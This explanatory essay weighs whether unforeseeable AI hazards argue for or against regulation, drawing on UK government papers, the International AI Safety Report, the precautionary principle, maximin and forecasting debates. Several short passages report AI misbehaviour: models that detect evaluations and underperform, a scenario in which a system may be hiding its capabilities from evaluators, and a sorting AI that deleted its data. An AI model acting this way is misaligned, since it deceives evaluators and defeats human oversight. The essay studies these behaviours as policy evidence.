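# Unforeseeable hazards as an argument for and against regulating AI

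## What "unforeseeable" means, and how official reports on AI use it

Governments have been writing rules for general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, since the early 2020s. Almost everyone agrees that nobody can predict with confidence what the next generation of systems will be able to do or what harm it might cause, and much of the argument over the rules is about how to respond to that uncertainty. Some people conclude that governments should act before the harm arrives, while others conclude that legislators cannot write sensible rules against a danger they cannot describe.

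The arguments for and against regulation both depend on the meaning of "unforeseeable", which can describe several conditions. A government may know about a danger but have no idea how large it is, or the danger may have occurred to nobody. An argument that works for a known hazard may fail for one that nobody has thought of, and official reports on AI, which both camps quote, do not always make clear which kind of hazard is meant.

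### Known and unknown unknowns

The American economist Frank Knight made the distinction that most later ones are based on in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. In one of his examples, a champagne maker loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting and can record the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone starting a new kind of business has no past record to consult.

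Writers on AI policy seldom keep to Knight's usage. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a survey of research that governments agreed to support, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. It then applies the word to a loss of human control over AI, even though there was no agreed probability for it. Some experts thought it implausible and others thought it likely within several years. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, objects to this habit, arguing that certain AI technologies present deep uncertainties, whose probability and impact nobody can calculate, and that "risk" is the wrong word for them. Fry's main target is the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into tiers by risk and regulates the higher tiers more heavily. Fry seems right that these probabilities and impacts can't be calculated,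 but that doesn't by itself invalidate the tiers, because a regulator can often judge one danger worse than another without having a number for either.

The more popular terms come from Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense. In February 2002, answering a reporter's question about Iraq, he distinguished "known unknowns", the things we know we do not know, from "unknown unknowns", the things we do not know we do not know. In AI policy, a known unknown is a hazard that people can name but whose probability or size they cannot reliably estimate. An unknown unknown is a hazard that nobody has identified at the time of the decision. Knight's "uncertainty" covers both, which is one reason his distinction alone will not settle the argument about regulation.

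The possibility that an AI system might help a novice make a biological weapon is a known unknown. Researchers can describe the steps such a person would have to take and test whether a model helps with each, but they cannot say how probable the outcome is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the same international report, record that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help. It is still hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining the materials, hold attackers back.

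Not knowing which capability will appear next is a different kind of ignorance, because a capability is not yet a hazard. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) gives the example of arithmetic. Researchers had reported that language models, which learn by predicting text, could add, subtract and multiply once they passed a certain size, although nobody had designed them to and smaller models could not. (Some experts dispute this account and attribute such skills to pattern matching in the training data.) Arithmetic is harmless, but if the new skill had been breaking into computers, the hazard would have been a familiar one and only its timing would have been a surprise. Most unexpected capabilities probably bring forward a known unknown in this way, though occasionally one might make possible a harm that nobody had considered.

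Examples of unknown unknowns have to come from the past, because describing a current one turns it into a known unknown. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as refrigerants that did not catch fire or poison people. For some four decades no one suspected that the gases damaged the ozone layer, until the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed the mechanism in 1974. More thorough safety tests in the 1930s would not have revealed this, because the tests looked for fire and poison, and the damage happened in the stratosphere.

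The word "nobody" in the definition needs some care. White and Lidskog (2021), in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, argue that ignorance depends on a person's position, so it is part of every decision about how to regulate AI. They see it as more than a gap for research to fill, since new findings raise new questions. They stress that developers, as well as outsiders, fail to understand these systems. Their account implies that a hazard can be unknown to a ministry but familiar to an engineer. The ministry cannot tell such a hazard from one unknown to everyone, but a law can require a company to report what its engineers have noticed, which it cannot do for hazards that have not occurred to anyone.

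### Two British papers from October 2023

Shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government published two papers on "frontier AI", its term for the most capable general-purpose models. The government presented neither as policy, though people have quoted both that way. One is a discussion paper that does not represent the government's position, and the other is marked "Not a statement of government policy".

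The UK government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, gives technical reasons to expect surprises. Developers can predict some improvements using scaling laws, which relate the computing power and data used to train a model to how well it predicts the next word of a text. This relation has held while both inputs grew by many orders of magnitude. Average scores across many tests also rise fairly smoothly. But researchers have documented individual skills that showed no sign of improvement up to some scale and then improved abruptly, and users have often found abilities that the developer had missed before release. Developers therefore cannot "reliably predict ahead of time which specific new capabilities" a larger model will gain.

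Testing a model at release does not show everything it will be able to do, because people keep improving models afterwards. Asking a model to reason step by step improves its performance on mathematics and logic. Giving it a web browser, or software that lets it plan and carry out a sequence of actions, can add abilities it lacked on its own. These changes take far less computing power than the original training, so many people can make them.

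From this, the UK government concludes only that more research is needed. A reader could use the same premise to argue for licences or for waiting, but either conclusion would need a further argument. The premise concerns only which skills will appear in a model and when, not whether the resulting harms would be new or just earlier than expected.

Participants at the summit itself went a little further. According to the chairs' notes, which the UK government published as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the roundtable on unpredictable advances thought it "very likely we will continue to be surprised" by what future systems can do. Its members added that models connect to other systems in so many possible combinations that outcomes are hard to anticipate before release. They concluded that developers must build and test new models rigorously in secure conditions, and that promised benefits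 do not excuse skipping the tests. The notes record a conversation, and the UK published them as chair of the summit, again not as policy. They are weak evidence about AI, but they show that officials and experts who could not foresee what AI would do were able to call for testing without first having to agree on what they feared.

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, produced the companion paper on future risks. Its staff consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. Two of the paper's numbered paragraphs seem to conflict, and people arguing for and against early regulation can each find a sentence that supports their case.

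In paragraph 84 the office calls the novel risks of future frontier AI "highly uncertain" because a new capability does damage only if the arrangements for managing it also fail, and nobody can predict such failures precisely. It adds that complex, interconnected systems might break down in unpredictable ways. This is the closest the paper comes to discussing unknown unknowns. Yet the office then sorts future risks into eight categories by extrapolating from those evident in 2023, and readers can check that list against later events.

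In paragraph 82, the office warns that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient. It argues that future risks will include more severe versions of present ones, so people who work on today's harms will learn which remedies work and be better prepared for later ones. This is a good argument for fraud, disinformation or biased decisions, but it doesn't apply to a hazard with no present-day counterpart, because there is no milder version to learn from. The warning is also about how to divide effort. Quoting it as advice against acting early ignores the words "at the expense of" and the same paragraph's recommendation to invest in mitigations now.

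The UK government's science office asked its experts when artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals people at most intellectual work, might arrive. Their answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. This disagreement was one reason the office distrusted numerical forecasts. Such forecasts can also miss the effects of combining several AI systems, and they may leave out changes in the law or in what the public will accept.

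So the office wrote five scenarios for the year 2030 in place of a forecast. It built them from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can get access to it, how well safety measures work, how widely people use it, and how countries get on with one another. Workshops with experts supplied the material, and a technique called general morphological analysis, which looks for combinations of variables that could plausibly occur together, turned it into five worlds:

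- Open-source developers link existing tools into autonomous agents, and the pace of change catches many people by surprise.
- Automation puts people out of work although the systems perform as their operators expect.
- Many moderately capable systems are in circulation, and fraud and other misuse swamp the authorities.
- A company launches a service badged as artificial general intelligence, and its evaluators cannot tell whether the system is concealing what it can do.
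- AI disappoints, and investors turn to fusion energy and quantum computing.

The office gives no probabilities for these scenarios and stresses that they are not predictions. Policymakers are meant to ask how a proposed measure would work in each one. A measure that looks sensible in a market of a few large companies may be useless against thousands of anonymous developers, and it is better to learn this before adopting it. The office deliberately left out mostly benign futures and new government interventions, so the set is no guide to how likely bad outcomes are.

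This is a reasonable way to handle known unknowns, because it relies on a test that anyone can run instead of unknown probabilities. It helps less with unknown unknowns, because workshop participants could only combine the variables they had thought of, even if the combinations were unfamiliar, and so could not identify a danger that lay outside those variables.

### The evidence dilemma

Countries at Bletchley Park also agreed to support the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who worked on it, and 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. The report called the problem of acting on thin evidence the "evidence dilemma", the name that most people now use.

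The evidence dilemma, as Bengio describes it, is that policymakers will often have to weigh benefits and risks before much scientific evidence exists, because AI sometimes advances rapidly and unexpectedly. Measures taken early may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities leap in the meantime. He gives the small-scale example of academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The faster a problem emerges, the harder it is to manage reactively and the more valuable preparation becomes. But while the evidence is incomplete, no one can be sure whether the problem will emerge or has already emerged. Bengio adds that early-warning systems may ease the dilemma, including ones that trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of danger appears.

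Bengio's own report soon became an example. The experts finished writing it on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored well above any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On one test of abstract reasoning, it reached a level that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written. He wrote that the results were relevant to cyberattacks, biological attacks, jobs and loss of control, but that there was no evidence about o3's effects in the world and no information to confirm or rule out major new or immediate risks.

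The episode is good evidence that a panel of specialists can misjudge the pace of progress over a few weeks, but it does little to show that there are hazards nobody has thought of. The surprising results were on tests that researchers had already devised, and Bengio's report already covered every danger he connected with o3.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change its course but cannot foresee its social consequences. By the time the consequences are clear, the economy depends on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive. In Collingridge's dilemma, early policymakers may have no inkling of the harm, whereas in Bengio's evidence dilemma they have some evidence and want more. With AI, the stage at which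 change is difficult can also arrive suddenly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall all the copies, so a mistake can become permanent on the day of release.

The wording changed in the February 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues now warn that acting too early may mean "ineffective or even harmful interventions", and elsewhere that it can entrench ineffective ones. In the 2025 edition, the main risk of a premature rule was waste. The warning about entrenchment extends to regulations Collingridge's point that technologies become hard to change once established. The warning about waiting, meanwhile, is milder. In 2025 they wrote that waiting might make mitigation impossible, and in 2026 that it could leave society vulnerable. These changes are small, but they make the 2026 text more useful to someone arguing against early regulation.

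In the chapter that sets out the dilemma, it is easier to find an example of an ineffective rule than of a harmful one. Some governments impose duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and the threshold does not count that computation. The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the models and incidents of the year that followed.

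Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why foresight is so poor, and these differ in what can be done about them. First, developers themselves struggle to predict what a model will be able to do. They train it toward a mathematical target, such as predicting the next word, that only partly matches what they want from it, and they cannot reliably trace how it arrives at a given output. Nobody has the knowledge needed to make these predictions well, and only better science will provide it.

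Tests can also fail to show how a model will behave in real use. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed when evaluated. Monitoring after release tends to reveal such problems, but by then people may already have been harmed.

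The remaining reason is that developers keep information to themselves. They know what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they often have in-house systems more capable than any that outsiders can examine. Independent scientists cannot repeat the work, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. This is not strictly unforeseeability. If a policymaker calls AI unpredictable and means that companies have not disclosed what they know, the natural conclusion is a duty to disclose. It is not a reason to hurry or delay anything else.

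The evidence dilemma is mostly about known unknowns, because a government cannot wait for stronger evidence about a risk it hasn't identified. The 2026 edition has sections on criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliability, loss of control, labour markets and human autonomy. These are all identified risks, but they range from well-documented harms to scenarios that rest on laboratory studies and theory. The dilemma does not arise with unknown unknowns, since there is no thin evidence to act on and no particular study to wait for.

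Bengio and colleagues go beyond the named hazards once, when discussing resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They write that AI's interactions with institutions and infrastructure may create "new and unpredictable risks" that current safety measures alone cannot prevent. They identify where an unforeseen hazard might come from but not the hazard itself, which is probably as much as anyone can do.

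Neither edition recommends specific policies, and Bengio leaves policymakers to decide how cautious to be about risks that remain ambiguous. Anyone who cites the evidence dilemma for or against a law has therefore added a premise about which mistake is worse. The best-known such premise is the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm.

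## Precaution: the argument for acting before the hazard is known

The most quoted form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. States agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ...". Each state was to apply this approach according to its capabilities.

The drafters had the environment in mind, but people who want early regulation of AI reason in the same way. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

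1. Advanced AI may cause catastrophic or irreversible harm.
2. Conclusive proof of the danger may arrive only with the harm itself.
3. Delay can close off remedies that are available now.
4. So the lack of proof is no reason to wait.

The conclusion removes one excuse for doing nothing, but a legislator who accepts it can still vote against a rule that costs too much or wouldn't work. The premises about proof and delay fit some harms better than others. AI-assisted fraud happens in many small cases, so officials can count them and adjust the law as they go, which they could not do with a loss of control that happens once.

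The premise about catastrophe doesn't specify the catastrophe. It could be an engineered pandemic or something nobody has thought of, and the evidence for these two possibilities is very different.

### A legal duty to act

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that because AI might cause human extinction, international law already obliges states to regulate it, rather than merely permitting them to act without proof.

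They start from treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, which have extended the precautionary principle beyond the environment, and conclude that it is now a general principle of international law. They argue that the alarm among AI experts meets Rio's threshold of serious or irreversible damage, even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. They then combine the principle with the right to life in human rights law, under which states have a positive duty to protect people. They also rely on a 2011 advisory opinion from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which tied precaution to states' duty of due diligence wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". On the danger of waiting, they quote the warning "The proof, we fear, will kill us", which Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, gave climate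 negotiators in 1991.

Druzin and colleagues cite in their footnotes authorities that contradict their position. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general or customary international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues also accept that its exact meaning, and therefore the duties it creates, are unclear. Their article is probably best read as an argument for what the law could become. Even if they are right about current law, the duty they describe concerns a specific hazard, human extinction after people lose control of a far more capable AI system. It would not cover a hazard nobody has thought of, because there cannot be plausible indications of one.

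### Maximin and a worked example

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) proposes a rule for deciding whether to act without proof of a hazard. When a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he argues, policymakers do best to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. He points out that they have long acted on dangers they could only estimate, such as climate change and pandemics. He thinks AI qualifies because most experts in the field see a substantial risk, although critics dispute the estimates he relies on. He therefore prefers meaningful regulation now to waiting. He called SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of frontier models, a small step in the right direction. The state's governor vetoed it two weeks later.

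An example shows what maximin involves. The figures are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome.

| | Technology is benign | Technology is catastrophic | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 60 | −200 | −200 |

A regulator who follows maximin compares the worst outcomes, −1,000 and −200, and restricts the technology. The regulator doesn't consider the probability of catastrophe, so the decision would be the same whether that probability was one in two or one in a billion.

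A regulator who follows expected value multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, permitting is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*. Restricting is worth 60(1 − *p*) − 200*p*, or 60 − 260*p*. Restricting is better when *p* is above about 4.8%. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, permitting is worth 89 and restricting is worth 57.4. At 10%, permitting is worth −10 and restricting is worth 34.

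The two rules therefore disagree only when the probability of catastrophe is below 4.8%, and a regulator may not need an exact probability to know whether AI is above or below that threshold. Agreement that the chance was at least 5% would be enough to justify restriction without maximin. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar point about choices without probabilities in *‘We simply do not know’*. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having wherever in that range the true figure falls. Maximin matters when credible estimates fall on both sides of 4.8%, or when there are no credible estimates.

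Even then, maximin needs further conditions. The philosopher John Rawls, who defended it in his theory of justice, thought it suited situations with three features: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the other options. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. He added that only credible threats should count, because otherwise any imaginable horror would determine policy. Tokson's word "nontrivial" serves the same purpose. But judging a threat credible or nontrivial requires a rough estimate of its probability, so maximin in its usable form still depends partly on probabilities.

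Rawls's condition about gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. In the table, meeting it requires treating the 40 points lost by restricting a benign technology as almost worthless. Sunstein objects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. If a precaution sacrificed almost nothing, nobody would need maximin to justify it. Tokson himself allows that regulation might be wrong if the benefits it blocks probably outweigh the harms it prevents. This concession is sensible, but a regulator who weighed likely gains against likely losses would no longer be following maximin.

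### Dangers on both sides

The table leaves out any danger that restriction might create. Suppose a third possibility is a disaster that only the restricted technology could avert, such as a pandemic that a vaccine designed with AI would stop. In that case, permitting yields 100 and restricting yields −1,000.

The worst outcome is now −1,000 whichever option the regulator chooses, so maximin no longer favours either. A common tie-break compares the next-worst outcomes, which are 100 for permitting and −200 for restricting, so it favours permitting. The options can still be ranked by expected value, but the evidence for restricting has to be stronger. If the avertable disaster has a 1% chance, restricting is better only when the technology has more than about a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. If it has a 5% chance, that threshold rises to about 11%.

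Sunstein (2003) made this objection in general terms in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He argued that every option, including inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a principle against creating such risks forbids every option and is "literally paralyzing". He also argued that people think the principle gives guidance because they look at only some of the risks. For example, they feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they neglect the side effects of regulation. The two-column table also leaves out some of the risks.

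Sunstein objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, in which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. He accepts that even a low risk of harm may justify regulation. His objection mostly doesn't apply to the Rio version, which calls only for cost-effective measures, but somebody still has to work out the costs of those measures, including the benefits they prevent.

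The objection is a serious one for AI because the dangers of restriction are easy to name. But regulators are not necessarily paralysed. They may have better evidence for one disaster than for the other, and the result also depends on how strict the restriction is. The figure of −1,000 applies only if the restriction stops the vaccine altogether. If it requires three months of safety testing, the vaccine arrives up to three months late and the loss might be −150. The worst outcome of restricting is then −200 again, and maximin favours it. Sunstein's argument defeats precaution as a general formula, but one can still argue that a particular measure is worth its risks.

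### The missing column

Maximin also requires a list of possible outcomes, and an unknown unknown would not be on it. In his later article, Sunstein discusses maximin only for cases where people can name the possible outcomes.

A regulator could add a column for "something nobody has thought of" to a payoff table, but would then have to fill it in. Entering −1,000 for permitting AI and a smaller loss for restricting it assumes that restriction would help against the unimagined hazard, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

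Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, can go wrong when a hazard is unknown. A regulator who applied it to refrigerants in 1930, considering only the known dangers of fire and poison, would have chosen chlorofluorocarbons, which were later found to damage the ozone layer.

European law on precaution also applies only after officials have identified a potential hazard. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows officials to use the principle when they have identified potentially dangerous effects of a phenomenon, product or process, and a scientific evaluation has left the risk too uncertain to determine. Identifying the effects comes before the evaluation, both logically and in time. Any measures should be proportionate, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and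 remain open to review as the science develops. They need not be bans, since the Commission also counts funding research or informing the public as precautionary responses. It accepts that the right decision is sometimes to do nothing.

The leading court case concerned antibiotics in animal feed. In December 1998 the EU's Council of Ministers banned four of them, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Officials feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, making related human medicines less effective. The Commission's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the alarm (Segnana 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). Pfizer challenged the ban in the EU's Court of First Instance and lost in September 2002 (*Pfizer Animal Health*, case T-13/99).

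The court held that authorities need not prove that the risk is real or show how serious it is. They may depart from their scientific advisers' opinion if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. They also need not wait for people to fall ill, since the precautionary principle exists to prevent that. But the court ruled out "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The Council won because it could name the harm and point to studies suggesting how it might come about, including one on live rats.

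By this standard, AI help with biological weapons could justify precaution. Loss of control is more open to dispute, because opponents would call much of the evidence conjecture. The European version of the precautionary principle covers known unknowns, meaning hazards that have been identified but remain uncertain. It does not support regulating hazards that nobody has identified, which the Commission and the court both excluded.

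### Ruin

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues offered a different defence of precaution in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), a paper mainly about genetically modified crops. They argue that ruin, meaning total and irreversible harm, differs in kind from ordinary loss. It makes sense to average a company's gains and losses when it can make back one year's loss the next, but this doesn't work for ruin because no later gains can follow it.

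A small chance of ruin becomes dangerous when the risk is taken repeatedly. If the probability of ruin in each round is *p*, the chance of ruin within *n* rounds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% a round, the chance is about 63% after 100 rounds and more than 99% after 500. Taleb and his co-authors would reserve the precautionary principle for irreversible harms that could spread through a whole system. They thought genetically modified crops met that test and small-scale nuclear power did not, because its accidents stay local.

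In the original two-column table, the ruin argument amounts to replacing −1,000 with an infinite loss. Expected value then favours restriction at any probability above zero, just as maximin does. The argument is a good reply to someone who dismisses a hazard because it is unlikely, provided that the danger is ruin and the risk persists from round to round. If each new generation of AI carried half the risk of the one before, starting at 1%, the total would never exceed 2%. The risk could instead grow as systems become more capable, and the formula cannot be used to tell which is happening.

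The argument does not answer Sunstein's objection if the disaster the technology could avert is also ruinous. Both options then carry an infinite loss, so the regulator has to go back to comparing probabilities. The argument also depends on someone identifying a route to ruin, or at least a reason to think one exists. Regulators could also choose the wrong target. In his later article, Sunstein thought genetically modified crops and nuclear power looked badly out of date as examples for maximin.

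### Complexity as evidence

The structure of a system might give a reason to expect trouble, which the ruin argument does not. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) treats AI as a complex system, one with many interacting parts whose overall behaviour is hard to work out from the parts. Such systems are prone to cascades, as when a power cut brings down the internet and the outage causes further power cuts.

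Kolt and colleagues find similar features in AI. Developers build many products on the same underlying model, so one defect can appear in all of them at once. Models learn from text that earlier models wrote, which can compound errors. In one set of experiments they cite, models that produced insecure code also gave malicious advice in unrelated contexts. They also imagine AI running the water supply that cools the data centres AI depends on. Other systems built like this have produced surprises, which gives some reason to expect a failure even if nobody can name it in advance. Kolt and colleagues fault the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, a definition that leaves out most of what worries them.

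Another argument for acting early is that the case for strong intervention can weaken with time, even as knowledge improves. Border closures do the most good before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The point about delay is fair, but the comparison is with a disease that officials have already identified.

The complexity argument comes closer than the others to dealing with unknown unknowns, because it suggests where to look for them. Kolt and colleagues expect AI in closed settings to pose less severe risks than AI connected to many other systems. A regulator could therefore demand more of a model that helps run a power grid than of the same model in an isolated laboratory, without predicting what would go wrong. But the evidence is mostly by analogy. It gives no estimate of how often surprises will happen, and it cannot show that they will be catastrophic or even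 harmful.

Regulation can produce surprises too. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that a new rule becomes part of the system it is meant to control. Companies may split up or relabel a product to avoid a high-risk category, or push the danger onto customers whom regulators watch less closely, so that compliance rises while the harm moves elsewhere. Paz argues from theory and does not measure how often this happens. He still supports regulation, but wants governments to simulate rules in advance, watch their effects and revise them. If he is right, complexity supports monitoring and easily changed rules more than a ban that would be hard to undo.

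## The argument that a hazard nobody can name cannot justify a specific rule

Opponents of early regulation often start from the same ignorance and conclude that legislators should wait until they can describe the danger. In full, the argument runs:

1. A specific rule must state who has to do what to prevent which harm.
2. Officials must be able to test whether the rule is proportionate and whether it works.
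3. A hazard that nobody has named gives them nothing to write into the rule and nothing to test it against.
4. So such a hazard cannot justify a specific rule.

If a law ordered AI developers to prevent all unforeseen harm, a company would not know what to change, and an inspector could not tell whether it had complied. If no disaster followed, nobody could say whether the law had prevented one. A legislator could make the law precise, for example by forbidding models to browse the web, but would then have to justify that choice by naming a hazard of browsing.

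This argument is hard to dispute for unknown unknowns. European law similarly requires officials to identify a potentially harmful effect before they invoke the precautionary principle. People disagree about how many of AI's dangers are unknown unknowns.

### Howell's case against risk management

Bronwyn Howell, who studies technology regulation at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, thinks that a great many of AI's hazards are unforeseeable. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), Howell argues that the EU and the US have based their AI policies on risk management, a method engineers developed for systems with precise, limited jobs. It probably suits older AI programs, which follow explicit rules. But nobody fully understands generative models, which produce endlessly varied outputs, or the societies in which people use them.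 Risk management depends on knowledge of outcomes that nobody has, so rules based on it cannot prevent harms that were unknowable in advance.

The usual model for precautionary regulation is medicine. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) explains that American regulators require extensive tests in laboratories and on supervised volunteers before a drug goes on sale. In an interview in *Regulating AI*, Pethokoukis and Howell (2024) discuss why this might not work for AI. A drug mainly endangers the people who take it, and its maker has contracts with the firms that handle it. By contrast, an AI developer may build on software that strangers wrote and have no control over what other developers do with the result.

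The comparison with drugs also supports the other side, however. Trials cannot reveal every effect of a drug, so regulators test for the harms they can name and monitor for others after approval. They still consider the trials worthwhile despite these gaps.

Howell would replace general rules with rules for particular uses and ways to compensate people who are harmed, including insurance. She accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns. A rule for one use is easier to write because the use narrows down the harm. For example, a regulator of hiring software can name unfair rejection and test for it. The EU's AI Act already partly works this way, since much of its high-risk tier is a list of uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Her criticism applies better to the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models.

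Insurance is harder to reconcile with Howell's premise. Insurers usually set premiums from past losses, as Knight's champagne maker could budget for burst bottles, but an unforeseen hazard has no past losses. Insurers can cap payouts, but then the victims of the largest disasters go without compensation. Howell's remedies suit harms that society can survive and learn from, and she does not show that unforeseen harms will be small enough for that.

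### What early rules might cost

Howell also objects that early rules can block useful developments or guard against things that were never dangerous. Her example is the law that required a man to walk ahead of a motor car with a flag. Lawmakers worried about speed because they knew about runaway horses, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag instead of judging the car, so they were unprepared when the flag disappeared.

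The flag requirement is also an example of entrenchment. The British Parliament imposed it in 1865, when the vehicles ran on steam, and did not exempt light motor cars from having someone walk in front until 1896. But the hazard was known. Parliament misjudged it and was slow to correct itself, which can happen with any rule. The argument that bad early rules do harm is therefore a separate one, and it applies whether or not anyone can name the hazard.

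Howell expects compliance costs to favour the largest companies, and fears that politicians who have passed a law will wrongly believe they have made AI safe. She also points out that Stanford researchers counted only 123 incidents of harm from AI in 2023, a tiny number compared with the technology's daily use. But the count includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and a low rate of ordinary accidents is poor evidence about rare disasters.

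Many of the benefits Howell fears losing are as hard to name as the hazards, since nobody can list the inventions that a rule would prevent. An opponent who dismisses unnamed hazards cannot consistently count unnamed benefits against a rule. Howell herself calls uncertainty "a two-sided thing", and if that is right, ignorance alone favours neither side. To conclude against a rule, she would need another principle, such as that anyone who wants to restrict other people must first justify doing so.

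### A named hazard without a trustworthy number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on that principle in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They object to burdensome policies, such as restrictions on openly released models, when the justification is an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

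This argument differs from Howell's. Extinction is a known unknown, and a legislator could write a specific rule against a particular route to it. But officials lack an estimate of its probability that they could defend to the people the rule would burden.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider ways to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Car insurers use past accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which records they choose. Nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough to use this method. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics.

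That leaves personal judgement. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another and still disagreed widely about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting specialists | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Forecasters' past accuracy does not show whose estimates of very small risks to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about one event in a hundred. On those events their average scores differ by roughly 0.01 under a standard scoring rule, so the average gap over all events is about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Random variation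 in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting a gap this small takes on the order of 100 million forecasts. A forecaster could therefore rate a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, and nobody would be able to tell from the record.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom.

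Tokson, who favours early regulation, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about freedom would invalidate a large share of existing law. He also thinks forecasters have more evidence than the two allow. Most extinction scenarios combine three events: someone builds an AI more capable than people, its goals conflict with theirs, and the less capable species dies out. Each has precedents. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. One AI system trained to sort data quickly learned to delete the data because that was quickest. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. Tokson argues that a forecaster can estimate the probability of each event and multiply the three together.

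Multiplying the estimates is valid if each one assumes that the earlier events have happened, but errors accumulate. Suppose the precedents place each step between 20% and 80%. The product could then be anything from 0.8% to 51%. The precedents may not constrain the steps even that much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal observes that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current technology rather than the future systems people worry about. The same doubt applies to an inference from a faulty sorting program to a superhuman machine.

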